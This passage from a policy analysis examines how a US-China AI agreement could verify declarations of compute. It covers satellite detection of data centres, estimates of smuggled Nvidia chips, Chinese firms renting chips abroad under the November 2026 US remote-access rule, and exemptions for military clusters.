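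### How large an omission would stand out

An undeclared site of 100,000 H100e would probably attract attention before long. It would need 120 to 210 MW of IT power if it used H100s or Ascends, and Epoch AI says its coverage becomes weak only below 100 MW. Analysts would also have time to notice the construction, since Bayin Ulanqab took about 15 months from land clearing to its first working building and Horinger took about 20. If someone became suspicious later, analysts could check archived images.

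Detection becomes much less certain between 50 and 100 MW, which is enough to power about 24,000 to 56,000 H100e of Ascends or 42,000 to 83,000 H100s. With newer Nvidia chips, even 100,000 H100e would fall within that range. Below 50 MW, satellite images alone would probably not be enough to find a site. The 17,000 H100e that could repeat Grok 4's training would need only 20 to 36 MW with H100s or Ascends, and a developer able to train across several sites could use even smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100e is far too small to find this way.

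These limits are judgements. A better test would be a blind search of a region where someone else knows the location of every large data centre.

Inspectors would also need to know which chips a building holds to tell whether it should have been declared. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 2.5 times as much compute as Zhangbei, although their IT power is almost the same, because it infers that the two sites use different chips. The 221 MW at Bayin Ulanqab could power 42,000 H100e of H20s, 123,000 H100e of Ascend 910Cs or 260,000 H100e of the newer Nvidia chips. Only the last two would exceed a threshold of 100,000 H100e.

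The halls may also be partly empty. Huawei's next building at Horinger can reportedly hold 100,000 accelerators, but Epoch AI assumes the company will fill only 76% of that space, the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding district. Construction photographs sometimes show how many rows of racks a hall will have, but not what its owner later installs in them.

Tencent, Chindata and GDS also have data centres in Zhangjiakou, the area around the Alibaba site, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. These add to the uncertainty because many could be running ordinary cloud services. A verifier who found an unlisted one could settle the question by looking at its chips, but would need the right to visit it. That right could perhaps cover any data centre above 50 MW.

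### The same companies in a complete inventory

The three sites in the first table hold about 236,000 H100e, or 13% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China. A complete inventory would also have to cover the other 87%, much of which is probably at sites too small to find in overhead imagery.

Strider and SCSP counted 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers behind the data centres they found, including 228 companies. If each of those companies forgot to declare 200 H100e in a laboratory or branch office, the inventory would be short by 45,600 H100e, but the list of large clusters would still be complete.

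Leasing makes it harder to say who should report. At Bayin Ulanqab, VNET runs the buildings and ByteDance may own the chips. The inventory would count 123,000 H100e twice if both companies reported them, or omit them if each left the reporting to the other. The State of AI Report avoids double counting by charting clusters under their owners and listing renters separately. An inventory could also require both parties to report each large lease, so that the verifier could match the entries.

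Leases also change faster than buildings. When Anthropic leased Colossus 1, control of more than 220,000 GPUs passed to another company with no change visible from above. A declaration of large clusters would need to record such changes at only a few sites. A complete inventory would need to record them for every rented server, or else leave out short rentals, in which case it would not always show who is using the chips.

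Companies would have more to lose from an inventory than from the short list. Their largest buildings are already visible, so declaring them would mainly reveal the chips inside. A full inventory would show rivals how many chips a company had bought, from whom, and how fast it was expanding. It would also show the US government where new export controls would hurt most. Firms with ties to entities on American restricted lists would have particular reason to worry. Strider and SCSP linked 29 of the 856 organisations they screened, including parent companies, to such entities.

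Baker and colleagues prefer declarations that use technology to protect confidential information. For an inventory, companies could submit encrypted entries and reveal only the ones that inspectors chose to check. This would keep most of the data from competitors, but to add up the total or match leases, a verifier would need to see more of the entries or use software that can compute on encrypted data. Both governments would have to trust that software.

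## Smuggled chips

Companies that hold smuggled chips have more reason than most to leave them off a declaration. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the compute in the country and excludes chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

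Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. One starts from known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, and the other from black-market sales inside China. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then resold, so the two methods should give roughly the same total.

### From known cases to a total

For the first route, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. Together they allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, were diverted. Nearly 90% of that computing power comes from two cases, one involving servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

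Epoch AI lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment changes the total far more. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases make up about 25% of all smuggling, with a 90% range that its main text gives as 10% to 80% and a footnote as 10% to 60%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so the central value relies on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

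A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that guess. Suppose three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest reached China. Subtracting another 20% for inaccurate reporting leaves about 153,000 H100e. If that is 25% of the true total, the total is about 610,000. If it is 10%, the total is 1.5 million, and if it is 80%, the total is 190,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Leaving out the Megaspeed case alone would lower the rough figure of 610,000 to about 430,000.

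For the second route, Epoch AI multiplies the number of black-market vendors by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The vendor counts come from reporting by the Wall Street Journal, which found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and the New York Times, which found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. With an allowance for buyers who import chips without a broker, the estimate is about 700,000 H100e (range 230,000 to 2.3 million).

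Epoch AI then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on known cases. Averaging narrows the range, which would be justified if the estimates' errors were independent, but some of the same chips probably appear in both. So the low end of 290,000 looks too high, since each estimate's own range extends lower.

### Three estimates with shared inputs

In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. It thought a concerted effort might later bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. CNAS researchers later estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

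ChinaTalk used that 140,000 as its figure for 2024 and added its own estimate of 312,000 H100e for 2025, for a total of 452,000. It counted every chip from 2024 as an H100, but according to Epoch AI, about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, which would cut the 2024 figure to about 103,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 is no firmer, since it was 240,000 until news of the Supermicro case broke.

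Epoch AI also took vendor numbers and sales volumes from CNAS. Like ChinaTalk, it used the Supermicro case and a Financial Times report that $1 billion in chips was smuggled over three months of 2025. Because the estimates share sources, their rough agreement only weakly confirms any of them. Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mostly because Epoch AI thinks about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell models. The chip counts are closer, at 466,000 for Epoch AI and 378,000 for ChinaTalk.

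### What prosecutors have proved

The table lists the cases behind Epoch AI's first route, with their status in late 2026.

| Case | Chips alleged | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Under investigation, no charges announced |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Fraud charges in Singapore |
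| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| Eight smaller cases | 17,000 | 17,000 | Indictments and press reports |

Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that most of them went on to China in unmarked boxes. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiracy and obstruction of justice. Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the company is not a defendant, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

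Sun's guilty plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but the $2.5 billion figure still comes from prosecutors. They allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. At Epoch AI's ratio of chips to dollars, that is about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e.

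The Megaspeed allegation is weaker. The 50,000 chips are the difference between the at least 136,000 that Megaspeed imported and the about 86,000 that Nvidia counted at the company's sites. Epoch AI says that possibly none of them went to China. The US government has investigated since 2024 without announcing charges (Mint, *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*), and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Company records of $13.3 billion in contracts do not show any hardware arriving in China (Mint, *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals*). Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary and found racks but no chips. An unnamed official told The Straits Times that investigators think much of the hardware went on to China (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026).

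The Hao Global case is much better established but small, with about 1% of the chips in the table. Hao Global's owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling, and Epoch AI takes the number of chips believed to have reached China from his plea deal.

New cases keep appearing. Constantin mentions a Californian charged with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, and Taiwan has indicted nine people over Nvidia's B300 chips. In November 2026 the US government counted 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't include any chips smuggled since.

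### Are the chips in large clusters?

A national total doesn't show whether smuggled chips are concentrated in large clusters. If the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's total went to separate buyers in lots of 300, about 1,550 buyers would hold them, and none would have a large cluster. The same number of chips could fill several of the largest sites in China.

The Supermicro servers are the best candidate for a large cluster. If all 141,000 H100e were in one place, they would exceed a threshold of 100,000. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. Even if the report is right, Alibaba could have spread the servers over many data centres. The indictment also describes a network of brokers, so the servers may have gone to many buyers.

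Black-market sales look much smaller. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. But a patient buyer can place many orders. Repeating Grok 4's training in 11 months would take about 44,000 H100s, or 147 orders of 300, at 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed. At 8-bit precision and 50% of peak speed, it would take about 17,000 H100s, or 57 orders.

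The most detailed evidence about where such chips end up concerns the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai that local media say could eventually house 800,000 servers. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times about the site and its links to Megaspeed's founder, draws on loan documents in which companies there offered restricted hardware as collateral. The documents describe a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, another Blackwell server and 32 servers with H200s. If each H200 server has the usual eight chips, the rack and the H200 servers contain 328 chips in total, not counting those in the other Blackwell server.

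Those documents cover only hardware that someone borrowed against, so there may be much more. The construction plans also call for more computing per unit of energy than Chinese chips could easily deliver. This suggests the operators hoped for a large supply of Nvidia chips, but not that they got one. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site.

ChinaTalk doubts that smuggled chips are suitable for large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them, though it is unclear how well other engineers could. On this evidence, a cluster of smuggled chips totaling 100,000 H100e would be surprising, but one of 10,000 or 20,000 would not.

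### Smuggled chips under each standard

Under a largest-cluster declaration, China would have to report every site above the threshold, wherever its chips came from. It would have to list a site with 110,000 H100e even if half of them were smuggled. The owner of such a site might report only the legal half to stay below the threshold. Inspectors could catch this by counting the chips, but only if they had a reason to visit. Smuggled Blackwells need less than half as much power as Huawei's Ascend 910C for the same computing speed, so a site full of them would be harder to spot.

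Most smuggled chips may be in clusters too small for the list. A complete inventory would have to include them all, and China's import records would be little help because shipments can be mislabelled. Hsu's company described its shipments as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). One of the firms at the Shanghai site received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia labelled "storage chassis", at $264,108 apiece. That price is too high for a storage chassis but about right for a server with Nvidia's older H100-class chips.

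The holders have little to fear from Chinese law. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* explains that receiving restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China, while the people who send them break American rules. The firms in Shanghai described their hardware in documents that reached Chinese regulators, so Beijing could probably find many of these chips if it wanted to. The danger to holders comes from Washington, which could trace their suppliers, put the holders on a trade blacklist or demand the hardware back as part of a deal.

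A verifier could instead start outside China. Nvidia or a server maker legally sold almost every smuggled chip, so the chips should be missing from where they were supposed to be. In 2023, CNAS proposed a registry of exported chips with random inspections, and estimated that inspecting up to 30,000 chips a year would cost $10 million to $12 million. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI compute. If 3% of the chips on a worldwide registry were missing, about 4,500 random checks would measure that share to within half a percentage point, or roughly 100,000 H100e, a large improvement on a range 1.3 million wide. But no such registry exists, and a missing chip might be broken or in a third country.

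Inspectors would also have to read each chip's number electronically. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto thousands of dummy servers before an American inspection. Location checks based on signal delay would not have helped much at that point, because they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse (Avellar 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

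### Getting holders to declare

One remedy is to declare each entry's location, holder and capacity in H100e, without requiring anyone to say where the chips came from. This works well for the short list but is harder in an inventory that inspectors can check, because they need to know a chip's model to convert it to H100e. Disclosing the model can amount to admitting that the chip was smuggled, since exporting a Blackwell chip to China has always required an American licence. Inspectors would learn more from a serial number. Bloomberg typed one from the Shanghai documents into a public warranty database and learned which company had built the rack.

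Inspectors could see the chip models in confidence and report only the capacity. They could also attach their own tamper-proof tags on the first visit and use those for later checks, so the original serial numbers would never leave the site. The holders would still have to trust the inspectors not to pass on what they saw.

An amnesty would deal with that fear more directly. Because the threat comes from American law, the United States would have to grant it. It could promise not to use a declaration to prosecute anyone, blacklist the holder or claim the chips. The amnesty would need a cut-off date earlier than its announcement. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100e in 2025, or 40,000 a month. At that rate, six months' warning could let in another 240,000. Holders would then have to prove when their chips arrived, which they could do with dated invoices or loan documents.

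One objection to an amnesty is that it rewards evasion. Firms that violated the spirit of the controls would keep better chips than firms that made do with the H20, and smugglers would expect another amnesty later. An amnesty would also be awkward for a government that is prosecuting 17 people and whose president has said he does not want China to have Blackwells.

A supporter could reply that the United States has no practical way to get the chips back, so an amnesty would give the holders little that they do not already have. The promise could also be narrow, leaving prosecutors free to pursue sellers with evidence they found themselves and Nvidia free to refuse to service the chips. This is a good answer for a single amnesty with a fixed date. It gets weaker each time a government repeats the offer, and it assumes that Washington values a fuller inventory more than the leads it would give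 up. Washington would give up fewer leads for a short list, because the amnesty would have to cover only a few sites.

The parties could also accept a stated margin of error and let some smuggled chips go uncounted. The margin would have to be enormous at present, because Epoch AI's range is eight times as wide as the 161,000 H100e needed to train Grok 4 in 90 days. An amnesty and random checks might shrink the margin, though perhaps not by enough. Suppose holders declared 600,000 H100e of smuggled chips, and random checks showed the true total to be 660,000, give or take 100,000. As many as 160,000 H100e could still be missing, which is about enough to train Grok 4 in 90 days.

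## Chinese-used compute in other countries

Chinese companies can use restricted chips in other countries instead of smuggling them into China. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms could use about 1,026,000 H100e of compute in other countries, more than they had from legal imports, from smuggling or from domestic production. Renting chips abroad was generally legal under American rules until November 2026. An inventory of every accelerator inside China would omit this compute.

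### Owning, commissioning and renting

Chinese firms own some of the foreign sites. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Malaysia had been adding around 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. He attributed a lot of it directly to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and to other Chinese firms.

American officials say that Chinese firms have needed a licence to buy advanced chips for their foreign subsidiaries since November 2023, according to Quartz (2026). In practice, the rule was unclear for almost a year from May 2025. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* reports that an industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in that time. Guidance in May 2026 confirmed the requirement but let data centres keep running the chips they already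 had.

In other cases, a foreign company builds a whole cluster for one Chinese customer. The best-known example is the one Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk calls it the biggest variable in its overseas estimate but doesn't give its size.

Chinese firms also rent ordinary cloud capacity. Patel named ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google. Less is known about the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. ChinaTalk has heard many stories of Chinese customers asking these companies for capacity, but doesn't know how many of the companies agreed.

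Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, is the best example for which a chip count is available. It provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by Malaysia's YTL (Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, citing the New York Times). Nvidia counted about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. If they are the same mix of models as the 50,000 that Megaspeed imported but Nvidia did not find, they amount to about 190,000 H100e, nearly a fifth of ChinaTalk's overseas total. This estimate includes all the chips Nvidia counted, some of which may serve non-Chinese customers.

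### Why the overseas estimate is so uncertain

ChinaTalk's estimate has a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, and its author calls it "the mother of all uncertainties". It comes from a simulation that repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain input and adds up the results. The inputs include ranges for the ByteDance cluster in Johor, Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. The author then scales up the total to allow for undiscovered capacity.

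That multiplier is a guess, and there is little to check it against. Cloud companies' accounts do not show which customers used which chips. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. The total also measures compute available to Chinese firms, which may not use all of it, and some of the same chips are presumably available to American customers too.

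The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, thinks remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's estimate of the share was higher, at about 36% already in April. If there are 1.8 million H100e inside China, a quarter of the total would mean 600,000 abroad, the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. If there are 2.6 million, the official September total, it would mean about 870,000.

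### Can Chinese firms train models abroad?

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use this compute for large-scale training because of latency, the delay before a signal arrives. A reader disagrees in a comment under the article, arguing that distance doesn't prevent training and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

Latency to China matters little for training a model abroad if the whole cluster is in one place. The chips in a Johor data centre have to exchange data quickly with one another, but not with computers in Beijing. The developer sends the training text at the start and downloads the model at the end. Suppose the text is 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each, or 60 terabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, sending it takes about 13 hours. Downloading a finished model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes less than half an hour.

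ChinaTalk's doubt makes more sense for the million H100e as a whole, since they are spread across many sites and countries. Even then, the methods Google DeepMind used to train one model across distant American sites would help.

Data rules probably affect what a developer trains on more than where it trains. They matter much more for a model trained on Chinese users' conversations than for one trained on public web pages. A developer could do the first, largest part of the training in Malaysia, then return to China for the part that needs Chinese user data.

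News reports also suggest that Chinese companies already train models abroad. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says that they use data centres in countries like Malaysia and Thailand to do so. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. If he is right, the chips were either abroad or smuggled into China. These reports don't give the size of any training run, but they are enough to reject distance as a reason for leaving foreign clusters out of a declaration.

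### Territory, ownership and use

A treaty could assign chips to countries by territory, ownership or use. Under a territorial rule, each state would declare the chips inside its borders, whoever owns them. Under an ownership rule, it would declare the chips its companies own, wherever they are. Under a use rule, it would declare the chips whose workloads its companies choose, including chips they lease. The use rule comes closest to the idea of a controller.

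Under international law, a state may claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, 2026). China could use the second principle to make its companies report foreign leases. Several states can have a claim to the same data centre, and Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control.

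An American cloud company might own a cluster of 40,000 chips in Malaysia and lease it to a Chinese developer. Malaysia would declare the cluster if declarations were based on territory, the United States if they were based on ownership, and China if they were based on use. If all three countries joined the agreement and used the same basis, the cluster would be declared exactly once.

An agreement between only the United States and China is more likely to go wrong. The table shows who would declare the cluster if the two countries could each choose their own basis for declaring and Malaysia declared nothing.

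| | US declares by territory | US declares by ownership | US declares by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| China declares by territory | Nobody | United States | Nobody |
| China declares by ownership | Nobody | United States | Nobody |
| China declares by use | China | Both | China |

Neither government declares the cluster in four of the nine cases, including the simplest one, in which each government declares the compute in its own territory. In one case both declare it, so their combined total is 40,000 chips too high. If Malaysia also declared it, that total would be 80,000 chips too high.

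Double counting is easier to fix than omission, because a verifier can match the two entries and remove one, while omitted compute has no entry to match.

Ownership can also be hard to determine. When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November 2026, it listed three of them under Malaysia. The Malaysian government says only two are Malaysian, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

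### The same cluster under each standard

An inventory that covers only China's territory would omit the 40,000 chips even if it were complete and accurate. A list of the largest clusters would include them if it covered clusters by who uses them rather than where they are, and if its threshold were low enough. At a threshold of 10,000 H100e, China would have to declare the cluster. At 100,000 H100e, it would not have to if the chips were H100s, but if they were B200s, the cluster would be right at the threshold.

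A cluster of 40,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training in roughly five months to a year, depending on precision and utilisation.

A complete inventory could also count compute by who uses it, but it would then have to include every server that a Chinese firm rents abroad. A list of the largest clusters would have to add only the large leases. There are few of these, and both the landlord and the tenant have contracts for them. Extending the list to foreign countries is therefore much less work than extending the inventory.

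### Short leases and several landlords

A count on a fixed date can easily miss rented chips. Suppose China declares its foreign clusters on 1 January and 1 April, and the developer leases the 40,000 H100s for ten weeks in between. Both declarations would be correct without including the cluster. Those chips could complete about 10^26 operations in that time, which is the reporting threshold for training runs in the American proposal of 2024.

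The solution is to declare the largest number of chips a company used at any one time in the quarter, along with the total chip-days. This lease would appear as a peak of 40,000 chips and a total of 2.8 million chip-days. Cloud companies bill by time, so they should already have the figures.

The developer could also rent 8,000 chips from each of five providers. With a threshold of 10,000 H100e per site, no single lease would count, and the providers might not know about each other. The developer knows the total, so a rule based on use should require it to add up its leases. A verifier could check the sum by collecting reports from all the providers and grouping them by the customer's ultimate parent, since the developer might sign each lease through a different subsidiary.

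### What the United States began to require in November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Chinese firms may still rent American chips, but their suppliers need an American licence above a certain volume. Officials will consider applications case by case.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 has almost the same TPP at 8 bits as at 16, so the threshold avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 proposal. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s.

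A supplier must get a licence before exporting or transferring advanced chips if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than this amount to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The same rule applies to Macau and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes.

Several provisions extend the rule beyond new shipments. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that a change of use counts as a transfer, so a data centre that bought its chips lawfully may need a licence when it takes on a large Chinese customer, even though no chip moves. Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" to Chinese companies must *obtain* a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, though the rule does not define "significant".

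Suppliers must also find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the law presumes the supplier knew of the forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the duty extends to customers' customers. For example, it covers a Singaporean firm that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

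One exception covers computing that only recommends products or content. ByteDance could perhaps use it for the chips that rank videos, if those chips did no other work and the supplier reported the arrangement.

A separate requirement covers all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. American companies are exempt if their suppliers report each month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the reports' contents, including the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

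The American owner of the 40,000-chip cluster would be exempt from the Malaysian licence requirement, but the supplier would have to report new shipments. The owner would still need a licence to serve the Chinese developer because, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, the rule on data centres has no exception for American companies. If the cluster holds H100s, it is more than fifty times over the threshold.

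BIS says the owner may already have needed a licence under an older rule, which it reads as applying when a Chinese firm uses more than half of a data centre's compute. If the 40,000 chips were in a 100,000-chip data centre, only the new rule would apply.

The rule still has gaps. It covers American-controlled chips in foreign data centres, so it seems to leave out Chinese customers of data centres inside the United States. It also adds up compute only within one site or across "linked" sites that share work as a single system. A developer could rent just under 750 H100s at each of 54 unlinked sites. If it trained one model across all of them, BIS might consider the sites linked, but each site's operator might have no way of knowing. It is also unclear whether a data centre must add together the capacity it provides to separate Chinese customers.

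The whole rule may also be open to challenge in court. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity was outside export controls, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A bill to extend the controls to remote access has passed the House of Representatives but has not become law.

### What host states and cloud companies could report

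These American records would go to Washington, and they cover sales and licences rather than a running total of chips. They would still help to check a Chinese declaration. The licence threshold of about 750 H100s is slightly below the 1,000 H100e per site needed to catch a slow repeat of Grok 4's training spread across many sites. If China declared its foreign leases above 1,000 H100e, American officials could compare much of the list with their own records. The overseas estimate is the vaguest of the four, but large foreign leases may be easier to verify than private clusters in China.

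Host states can report chips on their territory, but they know less about who uses them. Malaysia has 117 data centres, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), and plans to make operators disclose their electricity consumption and the number of accelerators they import. The requirement will apply only to chips under American export controls, so Huawei accelerators would not have to be reported. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the trade ministry does not yet have details of operators' customers in China and is still collecting them.

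Colocation companies, which provide the building, power and cooling for other people's servers, may also not know who ultimately uses them. Many have confidentiality agreements with their clients. A Malaysian analyst therefore suggested a secure channel for confidential reports, which could identify the sites concerned without publishing their customers' names.

Cloud companies know more, because they assign the chips and bill the customers. To estimate how many foreign data centres the United States could reach through such companies, Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value, the study's rough stand-in for compute. Among projects described as involving AI, the American share of value was 56%. Projects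 operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value, though this figure is probably too low, according to the study.

Washington could therefore ask American companies about roughly half of this capacity. The researchers found no operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the value. If American companies ran all of those, their share would rise to 84%.

The sample is not ideal for finding clusters that Chinese firms lease. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, and the researchers began by searching for "sovereign compute" projects, a term that fits national supercomputers better than a private data center in Johor. They also recorded each site's operator but not who rents it. Their 48% is the share of capacity whose operators the US government could question, and it does not measure how much of that capacity Chinese firms use.

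A cloud company can identify its direct customers, but those customers may be reselling the compute to someone else. In the reported Johor case, YTL has the building, Speedmatrix (a subsidiary of Singapore-based Megaspeed) ran the chips, and Alibaba used them. YTL could report a tenant and its power consumption, but only Speedmatrix or Alibaba could say whose workloads ran on the chips.

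## Military and classified compute

No reliable public total exists for the AI compute that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) owns or uses. Most of the evidence comes from tenders, in which military units invite companies to bid. McFaul and Bresnick analysed thousands of tenders in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and concluded that the tenders cannot show the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used 9,000 tenders in *China's Military AI Wish List*, none of them classified.

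The Chinese military's publicly known requests for AI chips are small. One PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s in May 2025. The business-intelligence firm WireScreen found about 500 attempts by military units to get Nvidia products between 2019 and 2025, according to Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. Many were for a single eight-chip server. If every attempt had brought in one such server, the total would be 4,000 chips. These records provide little evidence about Huawei chips, which the PLA has more reason to trust, and none about whether China has built a large cluster in secret. The US government does not publish a compute total for its own armed forces either.

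### Army clusters, rented clusters and state laboratories

The armed forces own dedicated clusters and use them only for their own work. These clusters are the easiest kind of military compute to define, but inspectors would probably find them the hardest to visit.

Military units also rent civilian machines. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, or about 1,100 processor cores for a year, from a supplier that could also offer Nvidia chips. Strider and SCSP report that the Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, a general-purpose AI centre, advertises help with drone development and military databases. They also found that 59 of the 856 organisations they screened had ties to the PLA, such as being registered suppliers. Such a tie might be enough to claim a military exemption, even though it isn't evidence of military computing. American companies could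 make similar claims, since the Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

State laboratories and universities often do both military and civilian work. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an researches missiles and military aircraft, but it bought two Nvidia H200s in October 2026 for its management school, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California simulates nuclear weapons on its El Capitan supercomputer, which has about 44,500 AMD accelerators, or roughly 44,000 H100e at 16-bit precision.

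### Three rules applied to one country

An agreement could cover military chips in full, exempt them, or require governments to report their number, model and location but not what the chips run.

Suppose that in the invented country described earlier, the armed forces own one of the three 120,000-chip sites and rent half of another, and one of the 18,000-chip sites is a state laboratory that spends a third of its time on weapons research. The table shows what the country would declare.

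| Rule | List of clusters above 100,000 | Complete inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | 3 sites, 360,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
| Exemption for chips the military owns | 2 sites, 240,000 chips | 880,000 chips |
| Exemption for chips the military owns or uses | 1 site, 120,000 chips | 802,000 chips |
| Size without use | 3 sites, 360,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |

The broader exemption removes 198,000 chips from the inventory but 240,000 from the short list. When the army rents 60,000 of a site's 120,000 chips, the remaining 60,000 fall below the threshold, so the whole site drops off the list. A drafter could prevent this by applying the threshold to the whole site before subtracting exempt chips. The laboratory is harder to handle because an inventory counts chips rather than hours, so it must include either all 18,000 of the laboratory's chips or none of them.

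If China declares the size of its military clusters but not their use, the totals are the same as under full coverage, but a verifier can't tell from the declaration what a cluster is doing. The army's own 120,000 chips could repeat Grok 4's training in about four months, and the declaration would still be correct and complete.

### What an unlimited exemption allows

An unlimited exemption defeats either standard if the exempt chips are enough for frontier training, or if a government can make them enough by adding civilian chips. El Capitan is already roughly large enough to repeat Grok 4's training in 11 months, although it was designed for simulations and might perform worse at training. Under such an exemption, neither country would have to declare a machine like this.

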